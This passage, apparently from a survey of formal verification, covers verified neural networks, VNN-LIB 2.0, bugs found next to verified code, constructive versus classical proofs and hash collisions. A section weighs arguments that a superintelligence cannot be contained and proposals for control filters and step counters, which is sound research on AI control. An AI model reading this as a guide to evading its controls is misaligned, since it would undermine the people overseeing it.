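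*TorchLean* describes a system that avoids the export step for networks written in Lean. The user defines the network once, and Lean turns it into a graph of basic operations that serves for running, training and proving. The type of number is left open, so the same graph has several interpretations:

- Real numbers, for ordinary mathematical theorems.
- Real numbers with rounding after each operation, for proving limits on the rounding error.
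- A bit-by-bit model of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which Lean can run.
- Intervals, for bounding the outputs over a whole region.

A theorem connects the second and third. For the basic operations, the bit-by-bit model returns exactly the real-number result rounded to 32 bits, as long as nothing overflows. A limit on rounding error proved for the simpler model therefore also applies to the bit-by-bit model.

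When an outside solver supplies bounds, the Lean checker recomputes the bound for each operation from the bounds on its inputs, and rejects any that is tighter than its own calculation supports. In one example, a network with 64 inputs, 10 outputs and no hidden layer labels 349 of 360 test digits correctly, and the checker certified 318 as robust, at about 0.03 milliseconds each. On 30 harder queries from a competition benchmark, Lean's own bounds proved 6, while an unverified solver proved 13.

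The explicit, bit-by-bit arithmetic is slow. In an experiment with a neural controller, a search for counterexamples took about 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds with this arithmetic. TorchLean therefore also uses Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, which run at normal speed, but the kernel cannot check their operations because they are external code. The 30 benchmark queries used these built-in numbers, so the 6 successes are verdicts from a Lean program and depend on arithmetic outside the kernel.

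Code for graphics processors is also unverified. Each routine corresponds to an operation with a formal definition in Lean, but only tests support the claim that the two agree. A theorem about the deployed network has to assume this agreement, which TorchLean doesn't prove for any real machine.

LeanDojo's *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean* reports that the project has since added automatic proofs of limits on rounding error for its operations. It can also import a PyTorch model with one added line of Python, and it then checks the imported graph's structure and types. This means the model must again be exported, and LeanDojo warns that the checks don't prove the graph matches the Python program.

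### Saying which arithmetic a query is about

Most verifiers receive their queries in a language called VNN-LIB. In version 1.0, users could not specify whether a query was about real numbers or floating-point numbers. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes this and other faults. The language had no formal grammar, so verifiers implemented incompatible versions of it. It also allowed only one network per query. To compare two networks, users had to merge them into one file, so they verified a file that they did not deploy.

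A query in version 2.0 declares each network's inputs and outputs, with a number type such as `float32`, and then lists conditions on them. A type checker rejects a query that compares an integer output with 0.5. Formally, a query is the question of whether some input of the declared type satisfies all the conditions. A verifier either returns such an input or reports that none exists.

Many verifiers can only reason about real numbers, and the standard would have had few users if it had excluded them. Roy and colleagues therefore added a type called `real`. Anyone who uses it in a query explicitly allows the verifier to treat the network as a function on real numbers, and accepts that the answer may be wrong for the network that actually runs.

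The networks are in separate ONNX files, and ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for part of the format, but by 2026 it had not announced a release date. Roy and colleagues deal with this by listing everything that VNN-LIB needs from a file format, including its number types, its comparison operations and the function that each file represents. They call a definition of these a network theory. Since the rest of the standard works with any network theory, a new version of ONNX doesn't require a new version of VNN-LIB.

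Roy and colleagues formalized the grammar, the typing rules and the meaning of queries in Agda. Agda accepts the formalization, which shows that the definitions fit together and that every well-typed query has exactly one meaning once someone supplies a network theory. This doesn't show that any verifier answers queries correctly, or that the C++ parser released with the standard follows the Agda version. ONNX has no formal definition, so what a given file computes still depends on informal agreement. Even a complete definition would assign a single function to each file, but a machine that varies its order of addition can compute several.

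### Bugs next to verified code

Ordinary programs can have the same problem. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. In April 2026, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described another AI agent's weekend-long attempt to break it.

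The author first removed the theorems and documentation, so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code had been proved correct and give up. The agent mainly used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether it crashes. After about 106 million runs, it had found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find two bugs in parts that the proofs didn't cover.

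One bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. This code reads the size of the compressed data from the file's header and requests that much memory without checking it against the file's actual size. If the header of a 156-byte file gives a size of several exabytes, the program runs out of memory and crashes. An attacker could use such a file to make the program unavailable to its users, which is called a denial of service. The agents had proved nothing about this part, so no theorem was false. A suitable specification would have been that the program never requests more memory than the file could need.

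The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. A 64-bit machine integer starts again from 0 after 2^64 − 1, so if n is 2^64 − 1, the runtime reserves only 23 bytes. The program can then write past the end of them, which is called a heap overflow. Lean's natural numbers have no maximum, so in a Lean proof n + 24 is always greater than n. When the report appeared, the bug affected every version of Lean 4 and a fix was awaiting approval. The runtime is separate from the kernel, so the bug gives no reason to doubt the proofs.

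The fuzzing is good evidence that the verified code has no memory errors. kirancodes.me attributes their absence largely to Lean's type system. The fuzzing adds little support for the compression theorem, because the theorem already covers every input up to the limit. The report compares the fuzzing outcome with a 2011 study of C compilers, which found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimization steps.

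By June 2026, slides from Lean (2026) gave a new version of the theorem. The caller now chooses a maximum output size, which replaces the fixed gigabyte limit. Like the old version, it doesn't cover the code that opens archives.

### What has to match

LeanDojo's *Why Verification Matters* gives a general form for such guarantees, in which a checked artifact and a list of named assumptions together imply a claim about the model. Before "the verified program" and "the running program" mean the same thing, someone has to settle at least the following, by proof or by an explicit assumption:

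- The verifier and the deployed system use the same file, read under the same version of its format. A hash like the one Vehicle stores can confirm that the file is unchanged. The steps that scale or crop the inputs also have to match.
- Every operation has one definition. The international standard for floating-point arithmetic, IEEE 754, fixes the results of addition, multiplication, division and square roots, but largely leaves exponentials and tanh to software libraries. Two machines that follow the standard can therefore disagree about a tanh network.
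- The precision and rounding rule are fixed, including whether the processor replaces extremely small numbers with zero.
- The order of operations is fixed, or the proof covers every possible order. Compilers may regroup a sum, or combine a multiplication and an addition into one step that rounds only once. The number of inputs processed together can change the order too.
- The compiler, the runtime and any graphics libraries carry out these definitions correctly. For programs extracted from Rocq, this includes the extraction step.
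- The specification covers all the code that handles untrusted input, including the code that runs before the verified part, and it limits the use of memory if a crash would do harm.

A network that uses only integers shortens the list. Integer sums don't need rounding and give the same result in any order, so a proof with exact arithmetic can apply directly to the running network. Someone still has to prove that no sum grows too large for the machine, the check that was missing from Lean's runtime.

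## When is a classical proof as good as a constructive one?

A proof that no sum in an integer network ever grows too large for the machine only rules something out, so it has no witness to supply. A proof that a server answers every request should include when each answer arrives, and a classical proof may leave that out. What a classical proof loses therefore depends mainly on the quantifiers in the specification, "for all" and "there exists".

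### Four kinds of claim

*A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) sorts specifications of long-running programs by how often something good must happen. Safety requires it always, guarantee at least once, recurrence infinitely often, and persistence continuously from some point on. In the table, n and m are steps in a run.

| Claim | Form | Software example | Network example | A finite run can |
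|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reachable state is bad | for all n | An archive reader never requests more memory than the file needs | A car with a neural controller never leaves the road | refute it |
| Something good happens | there is an n | A program halts | Training reaches 95% accuracy | confirm it |
| Every request eventually gets an answer | for all n there is an m | Every process that asks for the printer gets it | After each low-battery warning, a neural controller brings the drone back to its charger | do neither |
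| From some moment on, no faults occur | there is an n such that for all later m | After a power cut, a database eventually stops returning outdated records | A network that keeps learning eventually stops making mistakes | do neither |

The last column matters to anyone who monitors a running system. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) calls the beginning of a run definitive if nothing that happens later can change the verdict. One bad state definitively refutes the first claim. But a request that has waited an hour may still get an answer, and a system that has just failed may never fail again.

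Safety claims are the easiest to prove, but they are rarely enough. Manna and Pnueli give the example of a rule that two processes must never use a shared resource at once, which a program can obey by never letting either process use it.

### Claims that need no witness

A constructive proof that no reachable state is bad is a method that takes any n and returns evidence that state n is acceptable. If a program can check any given state, the method is trivial. As with Fermat's last theorem in the first section, the hard part is showing that the check never finds a bad state, which is a negative statement.

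The usual argument that a bad state is unreachable supposes that it is reachable and derives a contradiction. This form of argument is constructive, though many mathematicians would call it a proof by contradiction and assume that it is classical. *Five Stages of Accepting Constructive Mathematics* (Bauer, 2017) separates two kinds of argument that share that name. A proof of negation assumes P, reaches a contradiction and concludes "not P", which is exactly what the BHK clause for "not" requires. A true proof by contradiction assumes "not P", reaches a contradiction and concludes P, and only this kind needs excluded middle.

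A safety proof may still use excluded middle. In *Why are you being constructive?* (2022), Lawrence Paulson, the creator of Isabelle, points out that this does no harm if the conclusion is negative. Suppose someone proves that a buffer never overflows by considering two cases, one where a background task eventually halts and one where it runs forever. Nobody may know which is true. But assume that the buffer does overflow. The first case then leads to a contradiction, so the task does not halt. This is the second case, which also leads to a contradiction. This proves that the buffer never overflows without assuming that one of the two cases holds.

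For real-number inputs, the wording of the claim matters. Evidence that a real-valued score is positive must include a positive lower bound. But "the score is at least 0.1" means only that the score is never below 0.1, which is a negative statement, so Paulson's argument applies.

### Double negation

Paulson's argument removes one use of excluded middle at a time, but a proof may use it for infinitely many statements at once, such as "for every n, task n halts or runs forever". Kurt Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen found a translation in the 1930s that handles these proofs too. The version in Selinger's *Friedman's A-Translation* (1992) puts "not not" before every basic statement (such as an equation), every "or" and every "there exists", and leaves everything else unchanged. Constructively, "not not A" means that nobody can refute A, which is weaker than A.

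If classical logic proves a statement, constructive logic proves its translation. Similarly, if Peano arithmetic, the standard classical theory of the whole numbers, proves a statement, then Heyting arithmetic, which is the same theory without excluded middle, proves its translation. This works because Heyting arithmetic proves the translation of every Peano axiom. For example, the translation of an induction axiom is another case of induction.

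| Theorem of Peano arithmetic | What Heyting arithmetic then proves |
|---|---|
| No reachable state is bad | No reachable state is bad |
| Every program halts on its own text or runs forever | No program can do neither |
| Every request eventually gets an answer | No request can wait forever |

The statement in the first row keeps its full meaning, because it contains no "or" or "there exists", and a double negation before a decidable check makes no difference. So for safety claims in arithmetic, a classical proof is as good as a constructive one. These include claims about fractions, program states and quantized networks, since whole numbers can encode all of them.

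The translated theorem in the second row is true, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether a program halts.

### Friedman's theorem

In the third row, "no request can wait forever" seems weaker than "every request eventually gets an answer". The logician Harvey Friedman found a short way to recover the stronger statement.

Suppose a training program counts the misclassified examples after each pass and stops the first time the count fails to fall. We can prove classically that it always stops by considering the infinite sequence of counts it would produce if the run continued without limit. Some count in that sequence is the smallest, and the count after it is not smaller, so the program stops by then. The proof doesn't identify the pass, and no program can find the smallest value in every infinite sequence.

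The double-negated claim is that the count cannot keep falling forever. To prove this, suppose it does. We show by induction on k that no count is ever k or less:

- A count of 0 would have to fall below 0, which is impossible.
- A count of k + 1 or less would have to fall to k or less, which the previous case rules out.

But the first count is some whole number, so we have a contradiction.

Friedman's trick is to replace "contradiction" throughout the proof with the statement we want, "the program stops". The induction now shows that if any count is k or less, the program stops:

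- If the count is 0, the next count is not smaller, so the program stops.
- If the count is k + 1 or less, compare it with the next one. If it has not fallen, the program stops. If it has, the next count is k or less, and the previous case applies.

This is a constructive proof, and it provides a limit. If the first count is 12, the program stops after at most 13 comparisons.

Friedman (1978), in *Classically and intuitionistically provably recursive functions*, shows that the trick works in general. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves that for every n there is an m that passes some decidable check. Let A be the statement "there is an m that passes the check for n". The double-negation translation gives a proof in Heyting arithmetic of

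(A → contradiction) → contradiction.

Now replace every basic statement S in that proof with "S or A". Contradiction itself becomes A. The axioms of Heyting arithmetic are still provable after this change, so the result is also a theorem:

(A′ → A) → A,

where A′ is "there is an m that passes the check, or else A". Since A′ implies A either way, A follows.

If Peano arithmetic proves that a program halts on every input, Heyting arithmetic proves it too, so a classical termination proof is enough.

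The theorem applies only to statements of this form. In 1998 the logician Joseph Shoenfield asked on a mailing list about the statement "every x is in the set or not in it", where the set is semi-decidable but not decidable. Peano arithmetic proves this statement, but Heyting arithmetic does not. Kohlenbach (1998), in *Classical over Intuitionistic*, replied that the statement is equivalent to one of the right form only in classical logic. So an engineer cannot use classical logic to rewrite a specification and then apply the theorem. Persistence claims also fall outside the theorem, because "no faults after step n" is not a decidable check.

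Beyond arithmetic, Friedman's paper covers theories of sets of numbers, sets of those sets and so on, and Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), which is enough for most of mathematics. Any program that can be proved to halt in classical ZF can also be proved to halt in its intuitionistic version, and vice versa. This also holds for classical proofs that use the axiom of choice, since Gödel's work in the 1930s implies that ZF proves the same arithmetic statements with choice as without it. The type theories of Rocq and Lean would need a separate argument.

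Others had proved some of these results before. In the message *classical over intuitionistic*, Friedman (1998) credits the result for arithmetic to Gödel, but says his own proof is about 0.01% as difficult as the original.

### Markov's principle

The step from "no request can wait forever" to "every request eventually gets an answer" is an instance of Markov's principle, named after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Markov Jr. Under this principle, if a sequence of 0s and 1s cannot consist entirely of 0s, then it contains a 1.

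The justification is an unbounded search that reads the terms in order until a 1 appears. The search cannot go on forever, so it must end. With Markov's principle, the analyst in the first section who knew only a network's average score can try the fractions in the region one by one, knowing that the search will reach an input that doesn't get label A.

The objection to Markov's principle is that nothing limits how long the search takes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that the principle doesn't guarantee a 1 before the heat death of the universe. Still, the principle is much weaker than the limited principle of omniscience, because it doesn't provide a way to tell which sequences contain a 1 and applies only once somebody has shown that the sequence can't be all 0s.

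Markov's school accepted the principle. Errett Bishop, whose 1967 book revived constructive analysis, left it out of his system, and followers of Brouwer generally reject it. They allow sequences whose terms are chosen freely instead of by a rule, so proving that the terms can't all be 0 doesn't oblige anyone to choose a 1. In classical mathematics, the principle follows from excluded middle.

Verification seldom depends on this disagreement. Friedman's argument also shows that whenever Heyting arithmetic proves that a particular search cannot go on forever, it also proves that the search succeeds. This is Markov's rule, and even someone who rejects Markov's principle can rely on it. The rule requires a finished proof that the search cannot fail, which a verifier normally has.

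### Recovering bounds

Gödel published his own method, the Dialectica interpretation, in the journal *Dialectica* in 1958. It turns each statement of arithmetic into the claim that some function passes a decidable check on every input, and turns each proof into a program for that function. The programs are written in System T, a small language in which functions can take other functions as arguments and every program halts. A classical proof has to go through the double-negation translation first. From a classical proof that every request eventually gets an answer, the method then produces a program that calculates a suitable m from n without an open-ended search.

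The interpretation also extracts information from persistence claims. Suppose the perceptron from the section on training receives an endless stream of examples that meet the conditions given there. It then makes at most 100 mistakes, so from some moment on it makes none. Nobody can calculate that moment in general, because the last mistake may come tomorrow or in ten years.

For this claim, the Dialectica interpretation requires an error-free stretch of any length the user chooses. If the user wants a million inputs in a row without a mistake, we can divide the first 101 million inputs into blocks of a million. At most 100 of the 101 blocks can contain mistakes, so at least one has none. This gives a definite bound, but it doesn't guarantee that the next million inputs will be free of mistakes.

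*Interpolation-Inspired Closure Certificates* (2026) describes certificates that work in much the same way for physical systems. A certificate shows that a system visits some region only finitely often by providing a number that must stay at or above zero but falls by at least a fixed amount between visits. This limits the number of visits, but not when the last one happens.

Proof mining uses refined versions of Gödel's method to extract bounds from published classical proofs, so far mostly in mathematical analysis. Many of these versions find an upper limit on the witness instead of its exact value, which is easier and often just as useful. The size of the bounds depends on what the proof assumes. Kohlenbach (1998) notes that large parts of non-constructive mathematics need only principles that add nothing to primitive recursive arithmetic, a weak theory whose programs use only loops whose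 length is fixed before they start. Other familiar theorems need much stronger principles. One is the Bolzano-Weierstrass theorem, which states that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence.

### The dispute among practitioners

In 1927 David Hilbert compared taking excluded middle away from mathematicians to forbidding boxers to use their fists. Bauer concedes that constructive mathematicians had only a few isolated results at the time. Bishop's book changed that by rebuilding much of analysis without excluded middle. The argument today is mostly about whether constructive proofs are worth the extra work.

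Paulson thinks people often claim credit for constructive proofs without explaining the benefit. He complains of excellent papers "marred by silly, empty claims about constructive reasoning". He sees classical logic as just a slightly less precise language, in which "P" and "not not P" mean the same, and asks how often the extra precision of constructive logic matters. He observes that the most celebrated conjectures in mathematics seem to be "for all" statements, for which it matters little. Most safety claims are also "for all" statements, so it matters little for them too.

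Lean's textbook describes the classical position as a separation of concerns, in which one writes programs in one language and can use any mathematics to reason about them. For example, CompCert's proof uses excluded middle, and the compiler still runs.

Classical systems also tend to have better tools and libraries. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, 2019) lists automatic searches for proofs and counterexamples among Isabelle/HOL's strengths. A counterexample found this way is a witness in the full BHK sense, even though the logic is classical. Daggitt and colleagues used a classical library for the antibiotic proof because it already had what they needed.

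Bauer regards part of constructive mathematics as "logical hygiene", such as preferring explicit constructions and noticing needless uses of the axiom of choice. His best example for a programmer is the intermediate value theorem, by which a continuous function that is negative at 0 and positive at 1 is zero somewhere in between. For a classifier's score, such a point lies on the boundary between two labels. The classical proof repeatedly halves the interval according to whether the score at the midpoint is negative, which no program can always decide for real numbers. In Bauer's constructive version, for any tolerance ε there is a point where the score is between −ε and ε. The proof only has to establish that the score at each midpoint is below ε or above −ε, two conditions that overlap like those in the section on real-number inputs. Numerical software also works to a tolerance, so the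 constructive theorem describes it better than the classical one does.

Classical existence proofs can also be useless to a programmer. Lean's textbook proves that if a function never gives two inputs the same output, some other function reverses it. It follows in a few lines that a compression program with this property has a decompressor. But the proof defines the decompressor using the axiom of choice, so Lean marks that definition `noncomputable`, and a programmer still has to write a decompressor that runs. A classical proof that the written program restores every file is then as good as a constructive one, because whether it restores a given file is easy to check.

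Paulson and Bauer both take moderate positions. Paulson accepts that constructive reasoning is useful in some areas, such as a style of computability theory that assumes every function is computable and so need not mention Turing machines. In an interview on About Logic's *5 Stages of Accepting Intuitionistic Math & Proofs by Contradiction*, Bauer declines the label "constructivist" and says he is happy to cheat when he needs to. He compares constructive mathematics to the study of groups in which xy need not equal yx. Constructive mathematics assumes less than classical mathematics, so whatever it proves is also true classically. This is a good reason to write a widely used library constructively when doing so takes little extra work, because both constructive and classical mathematicians can then use it.

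For most safety claims, a classical proof seems to be as good as a constructive one. Claims with "eventually" are harder to judge, because Friedman's theorem allows an answer that takes a thousand years. Users usually want a deadline, and they can put one in the specification. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025), for example, defines reaching a goal as reaching it within a fixed number of steps, T. "Every request gets an answer within T steps" is a "for all" claim with a decidable check, so a classical proof of it is enough. Engineers will therefore often gain more by strengthening the specification than by requiring a constructive proof.

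Constructive proofs help with finding T, which still has to be done. Manna and Pnueli explain that one usually proves an "eventually" claim by using a measure of how far away the good event is and showing that it falls as the program runs. If the measure is a whole number and falls at every step, its starting value is a deadline. For the training program that stops when its error count fails to fall, the deadline is one more than the first count. The classical proof about the smallest count does not give this deadline.

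## Which safety properties resist constructive proof?

Putting a deadline in a specification removes one obstacle to proving it, but others remain. People who call a safety property "undecidable" or "unverifiable" may mean any of four things:

- No program can settle the question for every system, although a person may settle it for a particular one. An example is whether a program ever deletes a file.
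- Classical logic proves that something exists, such as a moment after the last fault, but no general method finds it.
- A method would find it, but nobody has the time to run the method.
- Nobody has stated the property formally. An example is "the system does no harm".

### Rice's theorem

The first section showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to every property that depends only on a program's outputs and that some programs have and others lack.

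The proof turns a test for the property into a test for halting. Suppose a program that runs forever without any output lacks the property. (If it has the property, use the property's negation instead.) Let G be a program that has the property. To find out whether a program P halts on an input w, we write a new program that runs P on w, discards the output, and then runs G on the new program's own input. If P halts, the new program behaves like G and has the property. If P runs forever, the new program also runs forever without any output, so it lacks the property. A test for the property would therefore decide whether P halts on w.

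Rice's theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, so a checker can reject every program that contains a command for deleting files. It will also reject harmless programs in which the command never runs.

The theorem also does not rule out a proof about one particular program. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so a proof of the conjecture would also prove the program safe. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and there is no counterexample below 4 × 10^18.

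In classical logic, a correct safety test for this one program exists because either the program that prints "safe" or the one that prints "unsafe" gives the right answer. A constructive proof that the test exists must also show which of them is right.

Pérez-Acle also shows that every sound checker, meaning one that never certifies an unsafe program, fails to certify some safe program. The proof uses the checker to construct a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety that the checker accepts, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the program would find it and be unsafe, so a sound checker accepts none. The program therefore searches forever and never performs the forbidden operation. Anyone who knows that the checker is sound can use this argument to prove that the program is safe. For the four checkers that Pérez-Acle tried,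 the program was only about 940 characters longer than the checker.

Programs like this have to be written on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions and set aside those whose behaviour could not be settled. About 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps caught every unsafe one.

Confidentiality is harder to check than a simple prohibition. Suppose a program must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it receives. If one run has published a number and the other has not, the second may still publish the same number, so watching the runs cannot confirm every leak. Nor can it confirm that there is no leak, because the reports may differ later. By contrast, a finite record can confirm that "the program publishes a signed approval before it acts", and nothing the program does afterwards changes that. Pérez-Acle recommends writing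 requirements in this form where possible.

Where that isn't possible, a checker can be sound but incomplete. Linux uses such a checker for eBPF programs, which are small extensions that run inside the kernel. The verifier admits only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones.

### Can anyone contain a superintelligence?

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the halting problem to AI that far surpasses the best human minds. They model such a system as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world. To contain R, a control program must block it whenever it would harm people and let it run otherwise.

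"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" proves that no control program can predict, for every program R and input D, whether running R on D will harm people. For any program T and input I, one can write a program that runs T on I and then harms people. This program does harm exactly when T halts on I, so predicting harm in every case would solve the halting problem.

That result is about all programs, and a superintelligence would be one of them. To connect the two, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can simulate any program on any input, and that its language includes at least one operation that harms people. They think a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change would have to be this general.

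The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replied within weeks with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that there is no general procedure for proving or refuting mathematical statements either, yet mathematicians have proved Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers study particular programs, and they could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines.

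The argument has a gap even if the AI does run arbitrary programs, because a system that can simulate a program can't necessarily act on the result. A web browser runs whatever code a page contains, and its designers try to stop all such code from deleting the user's files. They can block the operation itself without predicting which pages will halt.

The definition of containment is also very demanding, because it requires the control program to allow every harmless run. The theorem doesn't rule out a program that blocks some harmless runs along with all the harmful ones, and the simplest such program blocks everything. Alfonseca and colleagues proved only that no control program can block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. Their broader worry, that containment strict enough to be safe might make the AI useless, is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the halting problem.

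The theorem leaves room for proofs about particular cases, as one of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples has since shown. A busy beaver is a simple machine that writes as many symbols as any machine of its size can before halting. No program can recognize busy beavers of every size, and the paper noted that about 40 machines with five states were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the five-state machines with a proof checked in Coq, though the general problem remains undecidable.

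### Systems that are built to halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) accepts Rice's theorem and concludes that engineers should build systems from parts they have proved aligned, combined only by operations that preserve alignment, instead of trying to test arbitrary finished systems. A system is "aligned" here if a given program, the judge, approves its output for every input.

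An ordinary neural network always halts, so a program can decide whether the network is aligned by running it on every possible input and checking each output with the judge. Since this is usually impractical, Melo and colleagues propose a filter. If the judge rejects an output, the system instead returns a fallback output that the judge is known to approve.

An agent built around a language model can undo this guarantee, because it may run the model again and again without ever finishing, even though each run halts. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They want the limit low enough to make checking practical, on the order of 2^80 steps, instead of the 2^1,000,000 possible states of a machine with a million bits of memory.

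Some properties are undecidable even for programs that are guaranteed to halt. For any program P, we can write a second program that receives a whole number n, runs P for n steps, and returns "unsafe" if P has halted by then and "safe" if it hasn't. The second program halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever returns "unsafe" is the same as deciding whether P halts, which no algorithm can do for every P. Exhaustive checking works for a neural network that always halts and has finitely many possible inputs.

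The filter is the stronger idea because it doesn't require anyone to decide a difficult property. Every output is either one the judge approved or a fallback the judge would approve, which is a complete constructive proof. However, the filter needs a method that finds an acceptable fallback for every input. A chatbot can decline to answer, but a car that is already skidding may have no safe option. The judge must also consider related outputs together, because two purchases may each be harmless even though the products can be combined to make a poison.

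Melo and colleagues acknowledge that making alignment decidable does not make a system aligned, and that the main practical difficulty is writing the judge.

### Does the proof survive a change in the system?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that safety remains undecidable in general even if AI is restricted to finite, halting machines. A theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 shows that no program can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it holds in all finite structures. So although a program can check a system on any one finite machine, no general procedure can determine whether a system is safe on all of them.

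This is true, but it again concerns a procedure for arbitrary statements. Hardware engineers routinely need results that hold for machines of every size, and they can often prove them by induction. One such proof shows that a particular adder design works for any number of bits.

Gumbau Mezquita also considers systems that rewrite themselves, and proves that for many rules of self-modification, no program can decide for every system whether the next change will alter its safety status. The paper concludes that a program can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes.

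A particular self-modifying system can still be proved safe even when no program can correctly sort all possible starting systems into those that stay safe and those that don't. Suppose a system is safe if it answers every number with one at least as large, and suppose its first version returns each number x unchanged. To modify itself, the system computes its own answer to 0. If this is even, it adds 2 to all its answers, and if it is odd, it changes them all to 0. The successive versions return x, x + 2, x + 4 and so on. The system never stops changing, and a short induction proves that every version is safe. The same rule makes a system that starts by returning x + 1 unsafe, so the theorem covers this rule.

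*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. Even if such an AI can behave unpredictably, concluding that it will requires a separate argument, because a system that can run an unpredictable program may never run one.

### Safe forever, or failing at some time

Under the BHK clauses, even a statement that sounds as obvious as "every system either is safe forever or fails at some step" needs a proof. That proof would be a method that takes any system and returns either a proof of its safety or the step at which it fails.

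This statement is equivalent to the limited principle of omniscience (LPO), the principle from the section on real-number inputs that every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s is all 0s or contains a 1. LPO implies the statement because any system's run gives a sequence with a 1 for each step at which the system fails and a 0 for every other step. Conversely, the statement implies LPO because, for any sequence, we can build a system that reads the terms in order and fails when it reads a 1.

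According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no school of constructive mathematics accepts omniscience principles such as LPO, but the schools have different reasons. In recursive mathematics, where every sequence comes from a program, LPO is false because it would decide the halting problem. Brouwer's followers reject it because a freely chosen sequence may still contain a 1 after any number of 0s.

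A constructive proof can still show that a particular system is safe forever, or that it fails at step 50. The limited principle of omniscience (LPO) adds that every system either stays safe forever or fails at some step.

LPO is easy to use without noticing. Diener's *Constructive Reverse Mathematics* (2018) collects statements equivalent to it, including the infinite pigeonhole principle. By that principle, if two servers share an endless stream of requests, at least one receives infinitely many. Suppose server A gets every request until some alarm goes off, and server B gets every request from then on. If A receives infinitely many requests, the alarm never goes off. If B does, the alarm has gone off by the time B gets its first request. So anyone who knows which server receives infinitely many requests also knows whether the alarm ever goes off.

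### After the last fault

A fuse can blow only once, so in classical logic it follows that there is some moment after which it will not blow. If the fuse blows, any later moment will do, and if it never blows, any moment will do.

A constructive proof that there is a step after which a fuse will not blow has to give that step. Knowing the step lets us decide whether the fuse ever blows. If that step is 1,000, for example, we can watch the first 1,000 steps, and if the fuse has not blown by then, it never will.

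A general method for finding the moment would give LPO. Given any infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, we can change every 1 after the first into a 0. The new sequence contains at most one 1, like the fuse, so the method returns a number N such that no 1 occurs after position N. We then check the first N terms. If one of them is 1, the original sequence contains a 1. If none is, the new sequence is all 0s, and so is the original. We can therefore decide whether any sequence contains a 1, which is LPO. Conversely, if we assume LPO, we can find the moment by the classical argument above.

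The statement "at most one fault ever occurs" does not constructively imply "after some moment there are no faults". *On streams that are finitely red* (Bezem, Nakata and Uustalu, 2012) studies this difference by comparing several definitions of a sequence with only finitely many 1s. The definitions are all equivalent in classical mathematics, but constructively they give at least six different notions of "finite".

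For an engineer, the bound on the number of faults is usually the better thing to prove, because it comes with evidence and can be turned into a guaranteed fault-free stretch of any chosen length, as the previous section showed. For a particular device, it may still be possible to identify a moment after which no fault can occur. For example, if a technician removes the fuse at noon, it cannot blow after that.

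### Collisions that nobody can write down

A hash function turns a string of any length into a string of fixed length, called its hash. Two different strings with the same hash are called a collision. Vehicle, the specification language from the section on whole systems, stores a hash of each verified network. Someone who could make two networks with the same hash, only one of which meets the specification, could have that one verified and then deploy the other, and Vehicle would not detect the swap.

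Hash collisions exist. SHA-1, for example, produces 160 bits, so it has 2^160 possible outputs. There are 2^161 − 1 strings of at most 160 bits, so at least two of them must share an output. This pigeonhole argument is constructive because the sets of strings and outputs are both finite. A program that hashes these strings in turn will find a collision after at most 2^160 + 1 of them, or about 1.5 × 10^48.

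Designers of secure systems rely on it being impractical to find a collision in a hash function, meaning two different inputs with the same output. *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2007) shows that this property is hard to state mathematically. The obvious definition of a secure hash function is that no fast program outputs a collision. No such function meets that definition, because for each one there is a tiny program that simply prints a collision already written into it. Attackers can't use that program because nobody knows which one it is.

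When people call a hash function collision-resistant, they mean that nobody knows a fast program that outputs a collision, but mathematics has no definition of what humanity knows. Theorists usually avoid the problem by choosing a hash function at random from a large family, since a program cannot have a collision written into it for every member. Rogaway finds this unsatisfying because SHA-1 is a single function, and there is no sign that its designers picked it at random.

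Rogaway's solution is to change the theorems instead of the definition. A conventional theorem says that if a program can break some system, then a program exists that finds collisions. For a single hash function, such a program exists anyway, so the theorem provides no assurance. Rogaway's version gives an explicit method for turning any attack on the system into a collision, so anyone who knows how to break the system also knows how to find collisions.

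Digital signatures show how this works. Suppose a signature scheme can sign only 160-bit messages. To sign a longer message, hash it first and sign the hash. A forger may ask for signatures on messages of its choice, and succeeds by producing a valid signature on a new message X. Compare the hash of X with the hashes of the messages already signed:

- If it equals one of them, X and that earlier message are a collision.
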